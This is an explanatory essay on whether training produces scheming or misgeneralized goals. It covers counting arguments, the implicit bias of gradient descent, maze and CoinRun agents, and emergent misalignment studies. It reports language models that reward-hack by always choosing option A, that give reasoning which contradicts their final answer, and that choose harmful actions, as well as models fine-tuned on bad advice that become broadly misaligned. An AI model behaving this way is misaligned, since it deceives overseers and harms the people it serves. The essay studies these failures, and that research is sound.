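*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) answers with a parody of the counting argument. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that *overfits* (fits its training data but fails on new data) can do almost anything outside that data. More functions overfit than generalise, so by the same reasoning, training should produce networks that overfit.

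In one example, a network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. About 10^430,096,561 functions give the right answer to all 992. The share of these functions that also get more than half of the other problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to calculate, yet trained networks do generalise to new problems.

The count would be irrelevant if networks couldn't represent the bad functions, but they can. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. Many had parameters close to those that ordinary training finds, so bad solutions are available, but ordinary training usually misses them.

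Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should give every possible outcome equal probability if we have no reason to favour any. The probabilities then depend on how we divide up the outcomes. If the outcomes are "the system schemes" and "the system doesn't scheme", each gets 50%, however many goals would lead to scheming.

Belrose and Pope also consider the defence that indifference applies to goals but not to behaviour, because goals are more fundamental. This would make sense if a network had a "goal slot" whose contents could change while everything else stayed the same. They doubt that training builds one, since the network would have to keep information that is useless for its current task but might serve some other goal. On their view, to talk of an AI's goals is to describe patterns in its behaviour. Belrose later explained that this part of the essay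 is only for readers who still accept some form of indifference. The essay concludes that the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

### What should we count?

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher whose arguments for scheming Carlsmith cites, objected to the parody in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay. He thinks it should count the programs that implement functions rather than the functions themselves. A short program has a great many longer versions that contain useless extra code.

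Another participant illustrated the point with a network that can store a one-megabyte program. If a table of memorised answers takes up half the megabyte, about 4 million bits are free to take any value. If a general rule takes up only a kilobyte, about 7.99 million bits are free. Roughly 2^3,990,000 times as many programs therefore implement the rule as the table, so on the basis of this count we would expect the network to generalise.

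This answers the parody, but the argument for scheming then has to use the same measure, and nobody has counted how many parameter settings implement a schemer or an honest system. Other participants pointed to a talk in which Hubinger himself said there was essentially only one model whose objective is exactly what its designers want. But if versions that differ only in useless code are counted separately, there are a great many versions of that model too.

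Hubinger derived the preference for short programs by letting a universal computer read random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. One of the essay's authors replied that this setup strongly favours short programs by assumption, and saw no reason to expect reasoning about such computers to apply to neural networks.

In a later comment on the essay, a defender of counting describes a program that specifies a goal by reading whatever bits are in a certain part of memory. If that part has 30 bits, it has about a billion possible settings, only one of which is intended. Leaving the goal open also makes the program shorter, so on this view counting and simplicity are the same argument. But this part of memory is a goal slot, and Belrose and Pope doubt that networks have one.

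Another comment cites the CoinRun agents that trained with the coin placed randomly in a few levels. Astronomically many objectives fit that training set too, and most of them lead to strange behavior in new levels, yet goal misgeneralization became much rarer. A uniform draw over reward vectors predicts neither this drop nor the simple proxy that agents learned without those few levels.

### How strong a preference can overturn a count?

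A count can still limit the probability of an outcome if training only mildly favors some of the fitting goals over others. Suppose the conditions of the shutdown theorem hold except for the uniform draw, and training makes no goal more than k times as likely as it would be under a measure that gives swapped goals equal weight. Leaving aside the indifferent goals, the probability that the agent chooses shutdown with n rooms is at most k/(n + 1). With three rooms, the bound is 50% at k = 2 and 100% at k = 4, where it no longer rules anything out. With 999 rooms, the probability is at most 10% even at k = 100.

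For neural networks, k can be enormous. Networks trained on addition reliably learn functions that make up an immeasurably small share of those that fit the training data, so training's bias toward certain functions can outweigh almost any number of alternatives. This is Belrose and Pope's best evidence against the strict argument, which Carlsmith had already declined to rely on for a similar reason.

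Success on new addition problems shows that training strongly favours some functions over others, but it is much weaker evidence that training avoids schemers. A schemer would also add correctly, since its strategy is to do well in training and on tests. In *Summing up "Scheming AIs" (Section 5)*, Carlsmith asks why we would assume that training has produced a non-schemer if many goals lead to scheming and schemers perform close to optimally. Answering him requires evidence about which long-term goals training favours. Without it, counting goals supports neither his 25% estimate nor Belrose and Pope's 0.1%.

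## Which of the fitting objectives does training select?

For a linear model, we can calculate which of the fitting objectives training selects. In the coin example, gradient descent on the squared error changes both weights equally. If it starts at (0, 0), it stops at (½, ½) on the line of consistent weights, although the designer intended (1, 0).

The point (½, ½) is also the shortest vector on the line, with a length, or *norm*, of about 0.71, compared with 1 for (1, 0) or (0, 1). *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) gives the general theorem. If there are more weights than examples and the examples' feature lists are linearly independent, gradient descent from zero with a small enough step size converges to the *minimum-norm solution*. Each step adds a combination of the training examples' features to the weights, so the weights stay in the set of all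 such combinations, called the row space. Exactly one solution lies in the row space, and every other solution adds a perpendicular part that makes it longer.

If the weights start elsewhere, gradient descent selects the consistent solution nearest to the starting point, as *Deep learning* (2021) explains. If earlier training left the weights at (0.6, 0), both rise by 0.2 and stop at (0.8, 0.2). Starting from (0, 0.6), they stop at (0.2, 0.8), so the same data and algorithm produce a model that mostly values the end.

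Rescaling a feature can also change which reward function training selects, even though the class contains the same functions and the same ones fit. Suppose the designer encodes the end of the level as 2 instead of 1. The training example becomes (1, 2), and the minimum-norm solution is (0.2, 0.4). A coin alone is now worth 0.2, and the end alone is worth 2 × 0.4 = 0.8.

The rules for neural networks are less simple. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) studies networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. The minimum-norm solutions of these networks correspond to linear fits to a subset of the training examples, and the choice of subset can depend on the data.

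### What the maze agents came to value

Brown and Young studied the same question in their maze agents. A single score per object could largely predict the agents' choices. They trained 298 agents in total. The main analysis covered 108 of them, of which 12 trained on one goal object and 96 on two in succession. The other 190 trained with a distractor object in at least one stage. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

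To measure how much an agent valued each colour and shape, Brown and Young averaged the scores of all the objects with that colour or shape. Shape usually outweighed colour, but this depended on the particular features. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Crosses influenced the agents' preferences most, and black, the colour of the maze walls, influenced them least.

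Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When two successive goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new one. For example, an agent that had already learned to pursue red objects of another shape gained a much weaker preference for crosses from training on red crosses than a new agent did.

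### Training as projection

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model they call *latent policy gradients*. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, w, and simulates how training changes them. An object with features φ has the value

v = φ·Sw,

where the *saliency matrix* S determines how quickly the agent learns to value each feature. In an environment with a single object, the agent reaches it with probability p = σ(v).

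The simulated training maximises p + τh(p), where h(p) is the entropy of the outcome and τ sets the size of a bonus for randomness. The derivative with respect to p is 1 − τv, where v is the goal's value, so training stops when v reaches 1/τ. Brown and Young's fitted τ is 0.698, which gives v = 1.43 and a probability p of about 81%.

Training on a goal φ moves w only in the direction Sᵀφ, where Sᵀ is the transpose of S. If training continues until it converges, the result is

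w = w₀ + [(1/τ − φ·Sw₀) / |Sᵀφ|²] Sᵀφ.

This is the *projection* of the starting weights w₀ onto the hyperplane φ·Sw = 1/τ, the nearest point at which the goal has the required value. Training on several goals one at a time projects the weights onto each goal's hyperplane in turn.

Suppose there are two features, S = diag(2, 1), τ = 1, and the weights start at zero. The goal has both features, so φ = (1, 1) and Sᵀφ = (2, 1), which has squared length 5. Training gives w = (0.4, 0.2), and the values of the two features are Sw = (0.8, 0.2). S affects both how far a weight moves and how much it contributes to the value, so the first feature's value is four times the second's even though its entry in S is only twice as large.

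The projections also reproduce the effects of earlier goals. The table gives the learned values when every feature is equally salient (S is the identity matrix) and τ = 1.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In the second row, a red cross is already worth 0.5 when the second stage begins, because the agent values red. Training adds only the remaining 0.5, split equally between red and the cross shape. Crosses are therefore worth half as much as they would be without the first stage, while the value of diamonds does not change. If the goals shared no feature, their order would make no difference here, and Brown and Young found no strong order effects in such cases.

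The fitted matrix is not diagonal, so training on one feature can change the value of another. For example, training on diamonds makes circles more valuable, and training on crosses makes rings less valuable. If we use this matrix and start from zero, a red cross gets 67% of its value from its shape and a red diamond gets 44%, which matches the difference between the two agents.

The model uses 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents. In 87.71% of the clear cases, it correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often from the agent's training history alone. Accuracy was 79.03% when Brown and Young ignored episodes in which the agent reached neither object. These figures come from the data used to fit the model, but its predictions were almost as good on histories left out of the fit.

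Knowing all of an agent's goals improved the model's predictions more than knowing their order. A version of the model that ignored the order of the stages was right in 87.10% of the clear cases, while a version that used only the last stage was right in 77.28%. Order mattered somewhat more when Brown and Young fitted the model to agents with one goal and used it to predict agents with two.

All the agents learned to navigate mazes with the same algorithm and the same kind of image-processing network. The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, which sets the initial parameters and other chance events in training. Averaging over many agents reduces the seed's influence, but an individual agent's preferences might change if it were retrained with a different seed.

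### The same training with a different seed

The random seed may affect which objective training selects. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time, apparently because it had learned the goal's colour and not its shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) repeated the experiment in a smaller maze and trained over 1,000 agents in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*.

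Ramanauskas and Şimşek first found a difference between the gems and lines that was unrelated to the agents' preferences. The original software shrank each image before passing it to the agent, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about 20% of the time. After they removed this difference, most of their agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

When a green line replaced the red one, many of the same 100 agents, which differed only in their random seeds, chose the line, while others still chose the gem. The network receives each image as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow appears in both the red and green channels, so an agent can find the yellow line through either. An agent that relies on the green channel can recognise a green line as its goal but may miss a red one.

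Further tests partly supported this explanation. Agents trained on black backgrounds were about evenly split between preferring the red line and preferring the green line, and some had no strong preference. Differences in how strongly agents preferred green to red explained 56% of the variation in their choices between the yellow gem and the red line. Some of what looked like a preference for colour over shape was therefore an arbitrary choice between two colour channels that worked equally well in training.

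Of 512 agents trained with different random seeds to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. A designer who trained ten agents would probably not see one like it.

A single training run can select two different objectives. In Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent, the actor learned to go right, while the critic that guided its training learned to value the wall at the end of the level. They attribute this to different inductive biases in the actor and critic. If they are right, correcting the critic may not be enough, because the actor could still learn a proxy from a critic that valued the coin correctly.

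### Does training prefer simple objectives?

Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended objective because they use simpler features or provide more frequent feedback. In the keys-and-chests environment, for example, an agent can collect a key before it can open a chest.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, make the idea of simplicity precise for an idealised learner. The learner assigns probabilities to settings of a network's parameters and updates them after each training episode. After n episodes, it favours the region of settings with the lowest value of approximately

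nG + λ ln n,

where G is the average regret of the policy in that region. The *local learning coefficient* λ measures the policy's complexity. Roughly, it is lower when more of the nearby parameter settings perform almost as well.

Suppose a simple policy has a regret of 0.01 and λ = 10, while a complex one has no regret and λ = 30. The learner gives higher odds to the simple policy until n reaches about 19,800, when that policy's regret outweighs its advantage in simplicity. If neither policy has any regret in training, as with the two CoinRun objectives, the odds in favour of the simple policy grow in proportion to n²⁰, so more data of the same kind makes the learner favour it more strongly.

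Elliott and colleagues tested the prediction on an agent trained by ordinary policy gradients, which need not behave like the idealised learner. The agent had to reach cheese in a grid. The cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of the episodes and at a random location in the rest. The agent's policy developed in three stages:

1. It moved up and left with equal probability.
2. It headed for the top left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it could.
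3. It went directly to the cheese.

At each transition, regret fell sharply and estimated complexity rose. The agent therefore followed something like the corner proxy first, even though most episodes could have revealed the mistake. Those episodes eventually made the more complex policy worthwhile. If the cheese had always been in the corner, training would not have moved the agent past the second stage.

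This measure of simplicity depends on the network, so we can't get it by comparing English descriptions of the objectives. It also doesn't always select a single objective. The red and green channels provide equally simple ways to find a yellow line, and agents trained with different seeds used different channels.

### When the correct answer is always option A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran a similar test on language models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school mathematics problems into four-option multiple-choice questions and used reinforcement learning to train models on 1,266 of them, with the correct answer always at option A. Every reward was correct, but the objectives "solve the problem" and "choose A" both fit the data. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the options shuffled.

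Many of the models had learned to choose A. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and got 26% of the questions right, about what guessing would give. When the researchers trained it on shuffled options instead, it chose A 33% of the time and got 67% right. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems despite the biased training. Size was not the only factor, since the accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82% to 31%.

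Solving the problem and choosing A both fit the data perfectly, but a model may not be able to do both perfectly. A model that can solve two thirds of the problems is rewarded two thirds of the time if it tries to solve them and every time if it chooses A. Training therefore favours choosing A even without a preference for simple rules. A model that already solves nearly every problem gains much less by switching to A, which may help explain why the larger Qwen2.5 models resisted.

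The order of training may also have encouraged the shortcut. In the first of three stages, the models had to answer with a letter alone, and they didn't write out their reasoning before answering until the last stage. So a model could learn to choose A before it could earn any reward by working through a problem.

Some models reached the right number in their reasoning and then chose A anyway. A language model used as a judge rated 66% of Qwen2.5-3B's responses as having reasoning that supported the correct answer but a wrong choice, compared with 6% after unbiased training. A stricter check, which compared only the final number in the reasoning with the correct answer, gave 19%. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but by both measures the model could often still solve the problems, so this is goal misgeneralization under Mishra and colleagues' setup and not simply a loss of ability.

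The bias toward option A also spread beyond mathematics. On 50 questions about other subjects, biased versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 72–80% of the time, compared with 24–32% for unbiased versions. Mishra and colleagues then had the model choose between a harmful action and honest work. It chose the harmful action in 84% of samples when that was option A and in none when it was option B, so its choice depended on the option's position rather than its content.

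After 200 more training steps with shuffled options, some models recovered, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the questions outside mathematics. The new training contradicted "always choose A" only on mathematics problems in one format.

### Narrow and general misalignment

A second experiment compares two solutions directly. *Fine-tuning*, or further training, on harmful examples from one domain can make a language model give harmful answers in many others, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. If the examples contain only bad medical advice, "give bad medical advice" and "give harmful answers to everything" both fit the data. Turner, Soligo and co-authors examine why training tends to produce the general behaviour in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*.

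After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, a model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice from other domains did not reliably separate the two behaviours. The model still became generally misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. When the bad advice was diluted enough to prevent this, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

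They obtained the narrow behaviour by adding a penalty for any change in the model's answers outside medicine. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general test questions. They then compared the two solutions in three ways:

- **Loss and size.** The general solution fitted the medical training data better, with a smaller change to the parameters.
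- **Noise.** When the researchers added random changes of the same relative size to both solutions, the narrow one's fit deteriorated faster.
- **Further training.** When they removed the penalty and continued training from the narrow solution, the model became generally misaligned again.

A preference for small changes resembles the preference for the minimum-norm solution in the linear case, but here the general solution also has a lower loss, so the solutions are not tied. In the discussion of the post, one of the researchers suggests that the narrow model may need an internal test for whether a question is medical, and that occasional failures of this test add a lot to its loss. For example, if the general model always gives the bad answer in the data a probability of 0.5, its average loss is 0.69. A narrow model might give that answer a probability of 0.6 in 95% of cases but only 0.0001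 in the other 5%, where the test fails. Its average loss would then be 0.95, even though it does better than the general model in most cases.

Another participant doubted this explanation because language models are very good at recognising medical questions. The researcher said it was a possible mechanism that they had not yet confirmed.

The word "general" also overstates how evenly the behaviour spreads. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured the distance between 822 test prompts and the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal activations. After fine-tuning, answers to closer prompts tended to be more harmful, with an average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness of −0.73 across 12 combinations of models and datasets.

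They also changed the format of three datasets while keeping the content, for example by turning medical advice into computer code. This reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. If the model had learned only a simple concept such as "be harmful", we would not expect format to have such a large effect. The model may instead have learned something between the narrow and the general objective, as the agent that collected too many shields did.

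### Simplicity, salience and training history

The explanations based on simplicity, salience and earlier training overlap. A feature is salient if a network can start using it with little change to its parameters, so salience is a kind of simplicity measured from the network's current state. Earlier training changes that state, and therefore which features need only a small change. To separate the three explanations, we need experiments that vary one factor while keeping the others as constant as possible.

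Brown and Young compared agents trained on the same two goals in opposite orders, which isolates the effect of training history. The order clearly mattered when the goals shared a feature, but it explained little of the overall variation in preferences. The narrow medical model is a stronger test because its earlier training favoured the narrow solution. The model still moved away from that solution once nothing held it there, so the general solution's better fit and smaller size outweighed the starting point. The models that kept choosing A outside mathematics show the opposite result, but their new training included no examples from other subjects and lasted only 200 steps.

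Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for other solutions by varying the learning rate schedule during fine-tuning on risky financial advice. No schedule produced a clearly better-aligned model at a similar or lower training loss. The schedules may all have led to the same solution, or to different solutions that were similarly misaligned. The experiment used one model and one dataset, and all the runs started from the same parameters, so it provides little evidence about the effect of a different starting point.

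Their other results suggest that earlier training affects which questions a fine-tuned model answers badly. On the two larger sets of test questions, the fine-tuned model's harmlessness scores had an average correlation of 0.30 with those of the model before any instruction training. The model's internal activity before fine-tuning predicted 20–50% of the variation in alignment scores between questions. Different fine-tuning datasets still produced different patterns of misalignment, so the starting model alone did not determine the outcome.

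A designer could in principle calculate Li, Dai and colleagues' distance measure before training, because it requires only the original model and the fine-tuning data. But the researchers reported results for the layer of each network that gave the best correlation, which they could identify only after testing the fine-tuned models. The correlations are also between averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which hide much of the variation between individual answers. A designer could use the measure to decide which kinds of prompts to test first, but not to rule out a harmful answer to any particular prompt.
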